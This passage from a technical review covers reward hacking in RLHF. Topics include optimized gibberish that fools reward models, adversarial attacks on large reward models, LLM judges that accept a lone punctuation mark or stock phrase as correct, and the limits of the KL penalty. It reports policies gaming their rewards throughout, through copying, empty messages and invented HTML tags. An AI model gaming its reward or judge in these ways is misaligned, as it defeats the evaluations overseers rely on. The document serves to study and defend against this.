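On the adversarial reading, the gibberish resembles adversarial examples in image recognition, where a change too small for people to notice can make a network confident in the wrong label. A trained network relies on patterns that usually accompany the right answer, and an optimizer can exaggerate those patterns far beyond what a person would accept. On this view, every reward model has weak spots, and training a policy amounts to searching for them.

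On the missing-data reading, the reward model gives these strings arbitrary scores because its training comparisons contained nothing like them. Some of those scores will be high by chance, not because of anything special about the strings.

| | Adversarial reading | Missing-data reading |
|---|---|---|
| Random nonsense | Scores low, because high scores take a search | Scores vary widely, and some are high |
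| More comparisons | Weak spots remain | Helps if the new texts cover the gap |
| Larger reward models | Weak spots remain | Helps only as far as they extrapolate better |
| Retraining on failures | The search finds new failures | Failures become rare |

Arbitrary scores alone can't explain the 2019 gibberish. Suppose the score of every 24-token string were an independent draw from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 10¹¹² strings would be more than 22 standard deviations above average, but the best of the 2 million that a policy sampled in one run would be only about 5 above. The policy could not learn to produce higher-scoring strings, because one string's score would not help predict another's. Reinforcement learning needs regularities in the reward, such as a word that raises the score in most contexts. The sentiment policy's repeated adverbs suggest that its reward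 had such regularities.

The Amazon-review classifier produced that reward, so the famous samples are direct evidence about only one small network. Any general criticism of reward models needs evidence from other experiments.

### Random nonsense and optimized nonsense

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, tested the two readings most directly. Their main target was an open 8-billion-parameter reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models pick the better answer. They trained language models on its score alone, with no KL penalty, in two setups that turned the output into gibberish before the reward model scored it. For comparison, they scored random tokens and answers written by OpenAI's GPT-5.

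| Response | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – |
| Optimized gibberish, first setup | 33.64 | 97.6% |
| Optimized gibberish, second setup | 43.78 | 100% |

The random strings all scored badly, and the best of eight averaged only −2.33. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the high scores come from patterns found through optimization, not simply from unfamiliar input.

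This counts against the simplest version of the missing-data reading, but missing data could still explain why the reward model never learned to reject the optimized strings. The random strings were 2,048 tokens long, so the effects of individual tokens may largely have averaged out. The optimized strings, made of repeated fragments and tokens from different languages, are also unlike anything labelers normally compare.

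In an earlier search that found much less, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024, *Catastrophic Goodhart*) optimized sequences of 133 tokens against Starling 7B-alpha, another open reward model. Their best sequence scored 2.24, while the reference language model averaged 0.33. The sequence was also extremely improbable under the reference model, with a log probability of about −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like the reference model would have a KL divergence of 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average score. It could gain far more with the same divergence by favoring its better ordinary answers.

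The two studies used different reward models and search methods, and response length may also matter. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 2,048 tokens, and in one of their setups the score rose sharply only once the reward model received the full response. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger search might have found higher scores.

Researchers can check every possible response only when responses are very short, because the number of possibilities grows too fast with length. GPT-2's vocabulary allows 2.5 billion two-token responses and 127 trillion three-token responses. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) scored every possible one-token response with ten open reward models.

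### Weak spots in large reward models

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) attacked three highly ranked reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. They trained a policy to write responses that the target model scored above average but a second reward model scored very low. Human judges confirmed that the attack worked in 100%, 83% and 79% of the sampled cases. Policies trained for too long on the same reward models succeeded in only 18% to 24% of cases.

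Each target had its own weakness. The 27-billion-parameter model rewarded responses that just repeated the prompt, the 70-billion one tolerated gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the largest gave unexpectedly high scores to text without punctuation. Size alone doesn't remove such weaknesses. Size did help in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but these three models also differed in their training, so comparing them can't show whether it helped here.

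Adversarial images often fool several separately trained networks. Here, attacks on the 27-billion-parameter model transferred only weakly, and attacks on the other two did not transfer between them. This fits the missing-data explanation, since models should score text differently where the training data don't determine the score. But the attacking policy was rewarded partly for finding text that a second reward model scored low, so the setup made transfer less likely.

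### Feedback that keeps up with the policy

If missing data are the problem, labels on the policy's current outputs should help. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used an early form of RLHF to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People compared clips one or two seconds long instead of texts, and they normally kept making new comparisons as the agent improved.

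In one test, the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start. In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. This led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

The labels in this test came from the game's real score, so human error can't be the cause. Christiano and colleagues explain that the agent's behavior shifts during training, and a predictor fitted to early play captures only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong misses most balls and rarely wins a point, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and very few won ones. This example fits the missing-data reading almost exactly. The resulting behavior also made some sense, since playing Pong well requires keeping the ball in play.

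Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback has to continue during training. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues added human demonstrations in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) but still reported cases of agents exploiting the learned reward.

Language models start from a better position. A Pong agent begins with random moves, while GPT-2 already writes fluent English, and the KL penalty keeps the policy near the texts that labelers have seen. Even so, collecting labels throughout training helped Ziegler and colleagues with summaries, though not with style. The table shows how often labelers preferred a policy trained this way (online) to one whose labels all came from the original model's outputs (offline):

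| Task | Labels | Online policy preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 5,000 | 50% |
| Descriptiveness | 5,000 | 52% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% |

The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit summaries and doesn't explain the discrepancy. The offline summaries of Reddit posts were also often inaccurate. Style is probably easier to learn from few examples, and a 24-token continuation limited to a KL divergence of 10 nats can't drift far into unfamiliar text.

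However, the summary results are noisy. In the same evaluation, the Reddit policy trained with 60,000 labels beat the one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time. Doubling the labels should not make a policy worse, so differences of this size can arise between runs by chance.

Online feedback also can't correct the labelers' mistakes. The online policies copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news, and labelers preferred their summaries to human-written ones. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers checked mainly for copying because it was a quick way to confirm accuracy. More labels from the same people would have reinforced the copying.

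### Labeling one exploit at a time

Gwern Branwen's folk-tune project, *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, tried the repair that the two readings disagree about most. Between November 2019 and January 2020, Branwen repeatedly trained a small GPT-2 against a reward model, rated the resulting tunes, and retrained the reward model on those ratings. The project involved about 23 rounds and 7,429 ratings, which took more than 40 hours of listening.

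Runs repeatedly collapsed, usually onto a single exploit. Labeling variants of that exploit as bad stopped it, but a day or two later the next run would collapse onto another, sometimes only slightly different. Branwen had weakened the KL penalty because it seemed too strict for music. With the penalty raised again, training stayed steady for a long time and then collapsed abruptly.

Branwen stopped the last run before its expected collapse and compared the resulting model's tunes blind with those of the original model. The trained model won 93 of 210 comparisons, or 44%. The shortfall from half could be chance, but the result shows no sign of improvement.

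This looks like the endless supply of weak spots that the adversarial reading predicts. But the exploits slowly became more complex, and Branwen thought the reward model was gradually improving. Each collapsed policy generated near-copies of one tune, so a round of labeling trained the reward model on little more than one exploit.

Branwen thought the most likely cause of the failure was too few ratings, and named other possible causes. Each rating was a choice between unrelated tunes, whereas OpenAI's labelers compared continuations of the same text, which makes each choice more informative. The 25,508 comparisons also included automatic rejections of broken tunes, so the reward model may have learned more about faulty notation than about music. Because the project used one rater and a small model, it is weak evidence about what retraining could achieve on a larger scale.

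### Adversarial training

Bukharin and colleagues had much more success with the same basic idea. In each round, they added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary good response as the preferred text and a successful attack as the rejected one. They needed no new human labels, because they could assume the attack was worse. They then retrained the reward model from scratch and attacked it again.

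After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the repaired reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against ordinary ones. In the experiments with a simulated true reward, the best quality they reached was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was stability. The reward model's accuracy on the original RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so the repair would hardly have shown up on that benchmark.

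The contrast with Branwen's project probably comes from scale and variety. Bukharin and colleagues used reward models with 8 billion parameters and collected exploits throughout the attacking policy's training, instead of waiting for it to settle on one. Adding more than about 1,000 examples still made the final policy worse, which they attribute to the examples being too similar. The procedure also took three times as much compute as ordinary RLHF.

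Two rounds of retraining were enough against one kind of attack, which suggests that a search can run out of weak spots to find. But Zhang and colleagues' search finds gibberish that this attack would probably not produce. The most plausible explanation combines the two readings: gaps in the data leave errors, regularities in the network make some of them easy to find, and retraining removes those that a particular search can reach.

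### Ensembles

Another fix is to train several reward models and compare their scores. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues averaged the scores of three reward models, each trained on a different random sample of the comparisons. They also asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most, although this made the results worse in some tasks.

Averaging the scores of several reward models may not be enough to keep gibberish from scoring higher than ordinary text. If three reward models score an ordinary sentence 2.2, 2.0 and 1.8, and a piece of gibberish 8, 0 and −1, the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, so the gibberish still scores higher. Subtracting the standard deviation of each text's three scores, as a penalty for disagreement, changes the results to 1.8 and −1.7.

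Penalizing disagreement between reward models works if the models disagree about bad text, as the missing-data reading predicts for text the data don't cover. Bukharin and colleagues tested this with two reward models that differed only in the order of their training data. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on the attack responses. Disagreement is therefore a useful sign of low quality in strange text, but penalizing it adds noise on normal text.

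The attack responses came from a policy trained to make the two models disagree, so the result doesn't show how often reward models share an error. When they do share one, an ensemble doesn't detect it. Bukharin and colleagues review earlier studies, which found that ensembles slow the exploitation of reward models but don't prevent it. In their own experiments, adversarial training did at least as well as either way of combining scores.

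### Which flaws a policy finds

A false high score does no harm until a policy writes the text that receives it. This matters for language models used as judges, which read an answer, often next to a reference solution, and decide whether it is correct. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes judges that accept a lone punctuation mark, or a stock phrase that normally opens a solution, as a correct answer. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, reports false acceptance rates as high as 80% to 90% for such answers.

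Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, asked which of these flaws a policy would exploit first. They trained a small language model on math problems against seven judges, with no KL penalty, and tracked 14 kinds of trivial answer. Before training, they calculated an "exposure" for each:

exposure = 256 · p · f

Here 256 is the number of responses per training step, p is the share of the starting policy's responses that show the pattern, and f is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. A pattern with a p of 2% and an f of 60% earns about 3.1 rewards per step. One with a p of 1% and an f of 90% earns about 2.3, even though the judge accepts it on more problems.

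Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, but in only six of those runs was it also the pattern that the judge accepted most often. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a trivial answer was often the only one in its group to earn a reward and so had a large effect on the policy.

Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns in the policy's earlier training to see any exploitation. In three control runs without planted patterns, the policy exploited nothing within 300 steps. Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 responses matched any of the 14 patterns. That gives a combined exposure below 0.03 even with a judge that accepts everything, while the lowest exposure of any pattern exploited in the main runs was 1.92. A sensible starting policy therefore gives some protection by itself, which helps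 explain why deliberate attacks find so much more than ordinary training does.

The experiment also reproduced Branwen's difficulty. In four runs, the researchers blocked one flaw with a fixed rule, and the policy exploited a different one. Exposure correctly predicted the new flaw in three of those runs. Accuracy again predicted safety poorly. Of two related judges, the policy exploited the one with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, and the one with 93.3% accuracy in only one.

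One judge, with just 0.5 billion parameters, accepted each of the 14 trivial answers on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. No one has proved that every reward model or judge must fail, although the study did not train an attacker to look for other flaws in this one.

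## What does the penalty give up, and what does it fail to prevent?

Developers don't trust the reward model to score unfamiliar text correctly, so they use the KL penalty to make the policy balance scoring well against resembling the reference model. The resemblance is a safeguard, not a goal in itself, and it has drawbacks even when training goes as planned.

The penalty gives up some reward. It depends only on how much more probable a text has become, so an excellent answer and a piece of gibberish receive the same penalty if the reference model is equally unlikely to write them. Suppose the reference model gives the best answer to a question only one time in a million. With a β of 0.1, a policy that always gives that answer does better than an unchanged policy, after the penalty, only if the answer scores more than 1.38 standard deviations above average.

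The policy also tends to keep the reference model's faults. If two outputs have the same score, the best policy keeps the odds between them unchanged, so a fault that doesn't lower the score stays as common as it was. Ziegler and colleagues started some summarization runs from a model trained on human-written summaries, which often swapped names or merged sentences wrongly. Only 8 of its 30 Reddit summaries and 19 of its 30 news summaries were accurate. After reinforcement learning with 60,000 labels, the counts were 11 and 20. The penalty may not be the main reason so many errors remained, since the labelers may also have missed many of them.

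### Loss of variety

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the penalty is often a weak protection against collapse onto a few outputs. They find that, with common settings, even perfect training on the penalized objective would produce a policy that favors a single kind of answer.

Their argument uses the formula for the odds between two outputs. If the reference model is equally likely to write both, the odds depend only on the difference in score divided by β. With a β of 0.001, which they describe as common, a score advantage of 0.1 makes the better output e¹⁰⁰ times as likely, a factor of more than 10⁴³. In practice, the policy will never write the other output, even though it may be nearly as good.

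A different problem is that the best policy keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for answers with equal scores. In training on math problems, every correct answer usually earns 1 and every wrong answer 0. If the reference model is 15 times as likely to use one correct method as another, the best policy is too, whatever the penalty's weight β.

When both the scores and the reference probabilities differ, β decides which output wins. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, a familiar output scores 0.75 and a less familiar one scores 1, with log probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95 under the reference model. The two are equally likely when

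β = (1 − 0.75) / (5.95 − 4.05) = 0.13

When β is above this value, the policy is more likely to produce the familiar output, and when β is below it, the higher-scoring one. Only a β close to 0.13 gives a good mixture of the two.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches the seemingly opposite conclusion that a KL penalty prevents collapse. It proves that the best policy gives every output a probability above zero, provided that the reference model does. The proof is correct, but a probability as small as 10⁻⁴³ would satisfy it. Both papers use the same formula and differ only in how they define collapse.

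*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing range of answers to maximizing average reward, not to the KL penalty, which counteracts the narrowing. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing it, so that rare successes count for more.

GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the reward of every answer that scores above a chosen threshold. They pick one good answer, z, as an anchor, and give each good answer y the reward

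r̄(y) = r(z) + β( log ρ(z) − log ρ(y) )

Under the best policy, the probability of y is proportional to ρ(y) · exp(r̄(y)/β). With the new reward, ρ(y) cancels and leaves ρ(z) · exp(r(z)/β) for every good answer, so all good answers are equally likely. In tests on language models and molecule-design models, this change improved both quality and variety.

It could be dangerous with an unreliable reward model, though. Any gibberish that scored above the threshold would become as likely as a good answer, and there could be far more gibberish than good answers. The method is safest where a program can check whether an answer is correct.

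### Summaries that copied their source

The penalty can also work as intended and still leave a policy with bad habits. An early example is the copying by the 2019 summarization models, which came up in the last section. Ziegler and colleagues had trained them with the penalty on, and the text stayed fluent. The table gives the details:

| | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences copied whole by the reference model | 4% | 8% |
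| Sentences copied whole by the trained policy | 71% | 98% |
| Accurate summaries from the reference model | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Accurate summaries from the trained policy | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Labelers preferred the policy to human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |

According to OpenAI, the researchers disagreed with the labelers and found the human-written summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. The labelers even preferred a baseline that just copied the first three sentences of the source, choosing it over the human-written summaries 97% of the time on Reddit posts and 89% on news. The baseline also narrowly beat the trained policy.

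Labelers had instructions to reject summaries with information that wasn't in the text, but no instructions about copying. They were therefore free to use copying as a quick sign of accuracy, and the researchers suspect some did.

The agreement rates fit this explanation. On Reddit summaries, two labelers picked the same candidate out of four 46% of the time, while a labeler and a researcher agreed only 38% of the time. On sentiment, labelers agreed more with the researchers (44%) than with one another (38%). The labelers seem to have shared a standard for summaries that the researchers didn't share, although the estimates involving researchers have a margin of about 5 points.

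The reward model predicted what labelers would choose and the policy produced it, so the fault lay in the ratings. A KL penalty can't correct that fault because the penalty contains no information about what people want. In the sign-flip incident, too, the policy wrote fluent text while optimizing for the wrong goal.

The KL penalty for copying was also small. The reference model copied about 8.3% of its sentences on news. If it chose whether to copy each sentence independently, a three-sentence summary would be entirely copied with probability 0.083³, or about 1 in 1,700. A policy that wrote only such summaries, with the same relative probabilities as the reference model, would have a KL divergence of 7.5 nats from it. With the β of 0.1 used for news, the penalty would be 0.75 standard deviations of reward. The same calculation for Reddit posts gives 9.9 nats, but a penalty of only 0.3 standard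 deviations because β was 0.03. The actual penalties were probably smaller, since a model that has just copied one sentence is more likely to copy the next.

Copying made the summaries more accurate, and the policy was somewhat selective about what it copied. It began 78% of its news summaries with the article's first three words, but did so only 1.4% of the time when the article opened with a prefix such as "Winner:". The policy may not have learned this from the human labels, because the reference model also skipped such openings.

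### When a few errors are enormous

The copying policy exploited a small, common error in the ratings. Kwa and colleagues studied the opposite case, where the reward model makes enormous errors on very rare outputs. They modeled the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error and proved that the KL penalty can fail completely if the error is heavy-tailed.

An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Suppose that, for outputs of the reference model, this chance is t⁻². An error above 1,000,000 then has a probability of 10⁻¹². Now change the policy so that it produces such outputs with a probability of 0.001 and otherwise behaves like the reference model. The average reward rises by at least 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000. If α is the new probability and q the old one, the divergence is

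KL = α log( α/q ) + (1 − α) log( (1 − α)/(1 − q) )

The first term is 0.001 × log(10⁹), or 0.021, and the second is −0.001, so the total divergence is 0.020 nats. For comparison, if the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average by only 0.2.

A policy can get the same gain even more cheaply by choosing rarer outputs with larger errors:

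| Error above | Original probability | New probability | Gain in average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.1 | at least 1,000 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | at least 1,000 | 0.020 |
| 100,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.00001 | at least 1,000 | 0.0002 |

The general proof follows the same steps. We choose a threshold t and raise the probability of exceeding it to c/t. The average reward rises by at least about c, while the divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/q), where q is the original probability of exceeding t. For a heavy-tailed error, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches 0 as t increases.

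The true reward hardly changes, because almost every output is still one the reference model would have written. Training produces a huge proxy reward and no real improvement, which Kwa and colleagues call "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Someone reading a few hundred samples might notice nothing unusual.

The theorem guarantees that such policies exist, but not that training would find one. A run of 2 million samples would have about a 1 in 500,000 chance of producing an output with a probability of 10⁻¹², unless intermediate outputs led the policy toward it. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence.

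They also looked for heavy tails in practice and mostly didn't find them. When the open reward model Starling 7B-alpha scored 16,000 outputs of a Llama chat model, the scores roughly followed a bell curve. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify, but consistent with light tails. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences and found none with scores extreme enough to exploit at a low divergence.

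Later searches found gibberish with much higher scores, but the theorem matters only if the errors are large relative to how improbable they are.

Light tails don't guarantee success either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty can raise the true reward without limit. But in overoptimization, the true reward usually rises and then falls. They suspect that the errors in real reward models aren't independent of the true reward. For example, suppose the true reward follows a bell curve, and the reward model makes large errors only on answers within one standard deviation of average. The highest scores will then go to overrated, fairly ordinary answers, and selecting for still higher scores won't find better ones.

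Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does. Limiting the score to a fixed range, as researchers often do with Atari games, is one way to avoid heavy-tailed errors, but it can create a new error if the extremes matter. For example, a stock-trading agent whose reward can't fall below a fixed limit would have no reason to prefer a bad loss to a ruinous one if both reached that limit.

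### Why resembling an imitator may not be enough

The reference model is itself an imperfect imitation. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider a reference model trained to imitate people who can be trusted to avoid certain bad actions. Keeping the policy close to this model doesn't necessarily keep its behavior close to theirs.

Suppose the people never take some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The imitator is still good, since the people's behavior diverges from its predictions by only 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has a KL divergence of 0 from it, yet takes the action 1% of the time. The policy's divergence from the people is infinite, because they never take that action.

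Cohen and colleagues argue that a careful imitator must allow for such mistakes. They analyze an ideal predictor that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the people's behavior and gives shorter programs more weight. One program might describe a person accurately, while another might describe someone who behaves identically until some new event happens and then does whatever maximizes the reward. Both programs fit the data equally well until the event happens, so no amount of earlier data can show which one is right.

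If the second program is 30 bits longer, its weight is 2⁻³⁰ times that of the first, or about one in a billion. A policy that switches to maximizing reward after the event would then have a divergence of at most about 30 × log 2, or 21 nats, over its whole lifetime. This bound depends on how simply a program can describe the event and the reward, and very little on how harmful the behavior is. More training data makes simple new events rarer, but so slowly that the safe limit on KL barely rises.

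No real language model is an ideal predictor of this kind, so Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. The policy played a teacher in a written conversation, and an unmodified copy of Mixtral played the student. The reward was the sentiment of the student's replies, as scored by a small classifier. They first tried a fixed penalty per token, but it either kept the policy from learning or failed to restrain it once it had found a high reward, so they set a strict limit of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

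The teacher learned to send empty messages, which usually drew empty replies that the classifier scored as neutral, or 0.5 out of 1. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the policy also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more rewarded replies. It used most of its KL early in the conversation, when it started the loop of empty messages. Language models easily fall into loops, as the 2019 work on repetition showed, and after a few empty messages Mixtral predicted more of them, so continuing added almost no KL.

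GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's conversations to the 20-nat policy's in 89% of comparisons, and to the 10-nat policy's in 85%. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the policy diverges more from human behavior than it does from Mixtral.

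With the same total KL limit, empty messages were about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones when the limit was 10 nats, and more frequent when it was 20 nats. A low KL per token can therefore be misleading, because a policy needs to diverge from the reference model only once to enter a pattern that the reference model will continue.

The experiment supports the claim that a policy can exploit simple patterns in an imitator while incurring only a small KL penalty. It doesn't show that policies with near-maximal reward are usually simple, and the argument about advanced systems also depends on this. Silence happened to be both simple and well rewarded in this experiment, and it was rude but not dangerous.

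Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It would keep a set of plausible explanations of the people's behavior and give each action the lowest probability that any explanation assigns it. If three explanations gave an action probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the imitator would give it 0. It would ask a person for help with the leftover probability. As long as the true explanation is in the set, a system is at least as close to the people as it is to this imitator. Nobody knows how to build a practical version, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that any penalty strong enough to exclude radically inhuman behavior could also limit a system's ability to outperform people.

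### Sentences and plans

A related argument, common in online discussions, is that the penalty constrains sentences more than plans. It makes each sentence read naturally, but pages of natural sentences could still lead to a conclusion nobody wants, such as a way to cheat on the task.

If the reference model would follow such a plan in one answer out of 1,000 and the policy always does, the plan adds 6.9 nats to the KL divergence, whether the answer has 50 tokens or 5,000. The later tokens add little because, once the opening sentences set out the plan, the reference model would continue in much the same way as the policy. A single nonsense word to which the reference model gives a log probability of −10 could add more than the entire plan.

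The penalty does constrain plans, however, because it applies to the probability of the whole text. If we sort all possible texts by plan, the two models' distributions over plans can't diverge more than their distributions over texts. A policy limited to 10 nats of divergence can't always follow a plan that has a one-in-a-billion probability under the reference model, however fluent the writing, because that would take 20.7 nats. The argument that the penalty ignores plans is strongest for plans that are only mildly unusual under the reference model, because the penalty is the same whether the plan is harmless or harmful.

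The problem gets worse when a policy acts over many steps, because small changes in its actions can add up to very different results. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The policy chose insulin doses, and the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the original policy at each step left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

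Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare both how often two policies reach each situation, such as a given glucose level, and what they do there. This makes no difference for a chatbot that writes a single reply, but the researchers expect it to matter for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

### How likely can a rare output become?

Defenders of the penalty can reply that it still limits how often rare, terrible outputs occur, and Cohen and colleagues partly agree. If the reference model gives an outcome a probability of exactly 0, no policy with a finite KL divergence from that model can produce it. A limit on total variation distance, another common way to compare distributions, doesn't rule such outcomes out, because a policy can stay within the limit and still move a fixed amount of probability to any outcome.

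For outcomes that are merely rare, people sometimes state the limit incorrectly. A divergence of 10 nats does not mean that no output can become more than e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely. KL divergence is an average, so a policy can use most of it on one rare output and leave the rest of its behavior almost unchanged. If an outcome has a probability of q under the reference model and p under the policy, the correct condition is

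p log( p/q ) + (1 − p) log( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ) ≤ KL(π, ρ)

The table shows the largest p that this allows:

| Reference probability q | Largest p at 1 nat | Largest p at 10 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 9.5% | 76% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 5.9% | 52% |
| 10⁻¹² | 4.3% | 39% |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.45% | 4.4% |

With a KL divergence of 10 nats, a policy can produce an outcome in 39% of its outputs even if the reference model produces it only once in a trillion, which makes the outcome 390 billion times as likely. For very rare outcomes, the highest probability the policy can reach is roughly the KL divergence divided by log(1/q), where q is the outcome's probability under the reference model. This limit falls very slowly as q shrinks. The factor of 22,000 is correct only for a policy that always produces the outcome, which 10 nats allows if the reference model produces it at least once in 22,000 outputs.

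The KL penalty still helps against ordinary gibberish, which can have a log probability hundreds or thousands of nats below 0 under the reference model. A policy with a small divergence from that model can rarely write such text. A small divergence gives much less assurance about shorter or more natural outputs.

Limiting the range of scores gives a firmer guarantee. If all scores lie within a range of width w, the best policy makes no output more than e^(w/β) times as likely as the reference model does. With a range of 1 and a β of 0.1, this limit is the same factor of 22,000 as before, but it now applies to every output. A range of 8 with the same β raises the limit to e⁸⁰, so the guarantee depends on both the range and β.

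Another method, quantilization, directly limits how much more likely an output can become. It picks at random from, say, the highest-scoring 1% of the reference model's outputs, so no output can become more than 100 times as likely. An output with a one-in-a-trillion chance under the reference model would then have at most a one-in-ten-billion chance. The same limit also keeps very good answers rare if they start out equally rare.

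### Replacing KL with chi-squared

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a penalty that rises much faster for outputs the reference model would hardly ever produce. They replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which for a single reply is

χ²(π, ρ) = E[ π(y|x)/ρ(y|x) − 1 ]

Like KL, chi-squared uses an average over the policy's own outputs, but it averages the probability ratio instead of the ratio's logarithm. If an output becomes a billion times as likely, it contributes 20.7 to the KL average and a billion to the chi-squared average, before weighting by how often the policy produces it.

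This makes a large difference in the heavy-tail example. All three policies in that table have a chi-squared divergence of about 1,000,000, although their KL divergence falls from 1.5 to 0.0002 nats. Choosing ever rarer outputs no longer reduces the divergence needed for the same gain. The limit on the probability of rare outcomes is also much tighter. With a chi-squared divergence of 100, a one-in-a-trillion outcome can't become more likely than about 1 in 100,000.

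Laidlaw and colleagues also derive a guarantee about the true reward. Let r now stand for the correlation between the proxy and true rewards on the reference model's behavior, and measure both gains in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ) / r

If the correlation is 0.8, the proxy gain is 0.9 and the chi-squared divergence is 1, the true gain is at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.375. When this lower bound is above 0, the policy can't be worse on average than the one it started from. KL divergence gives no comparable guarantee from the correlation alone.

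To use the formula, developers need to know the correlation between the proxy reward and a true reward that they usually can't measure. The formula also requires the rewards to have finite variance, so it doesn't apply to the heavy-tail example above. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition of a correlated proxy and also calls for a stronger penalty when the correlation is weaker.

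In Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF experiment, a larger reward model supplied the true reward. The table shows the median of five runs at the best setting for each penalty, alongside the glucose simulator, where a result closer to 0 is better:

| Training | RLHF | Glucose control (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 16.37 | −72.6 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 |
| KL on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 |
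| Chi-squared on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 |
| KL on situations and actions | – | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared on situations and actions | – | −47.6 |

In RLHF, the chi-squared penalty did slightly better than the KL penalty, but the gap of 0.13 was smaller than the spread between the KL runs (0.27). The chi-squared runs were more consistent, with a spread of 0.07. In the glucose simulator, the choice between KL and chi-squared mattered far less than whether the penalty covered the situations the policy reached. Penalties on actions alone prevented disaster but gave no improvement over the original policy.

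There is therefore little evidence for changing the divergence in ordinary RLHF. The case for measuring consequences in longer tasks is stronger, but doing so is harder because it requires training another network to estimate how often each policy reaches each situation. Lambert observes that many alternatives to the KL penalty have appeared in papers and then disappeared from the next generation of models.

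## When can training do without the penalty?

If the KL penalty compensates for a reward model that is unreliable on unfamiliar text, it should matter less when the reward is more reliable. We can test this on problems with checkable answers, such as math and coding, where a program compares the policy's final answer with the known one or runs its code against tests. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and it doesn't come from a network trained on human choices.

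Ackermann and colleagues came close to running this test directly. They trained small Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with two kinds of grading. In some runs a fixed rule checked the answer. In others, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters read the problem, the correct answer and the policy's response, then gave a score from 1 to 5. The table shows accuracy on new problems:

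| | Rule, 0.5 billion | Rule, 1.5 billion | Judge, 0.5 billion | Judge, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |

With the rule, the penalty made almost no difference to the larger model and lowered the smaller one's score by 8 points. With the judge, the larger model did far worse after training without a penalty than it had before training, even though the judge was given the correct answer. Policies trained this way wrote excessive brackets and made-up HTML tags, which raised the judge's scores. The smaller model's gap under the judge is within the variation between runs, but the larger model's fall from 37.5% to 1.9% is hard to put down to chance.

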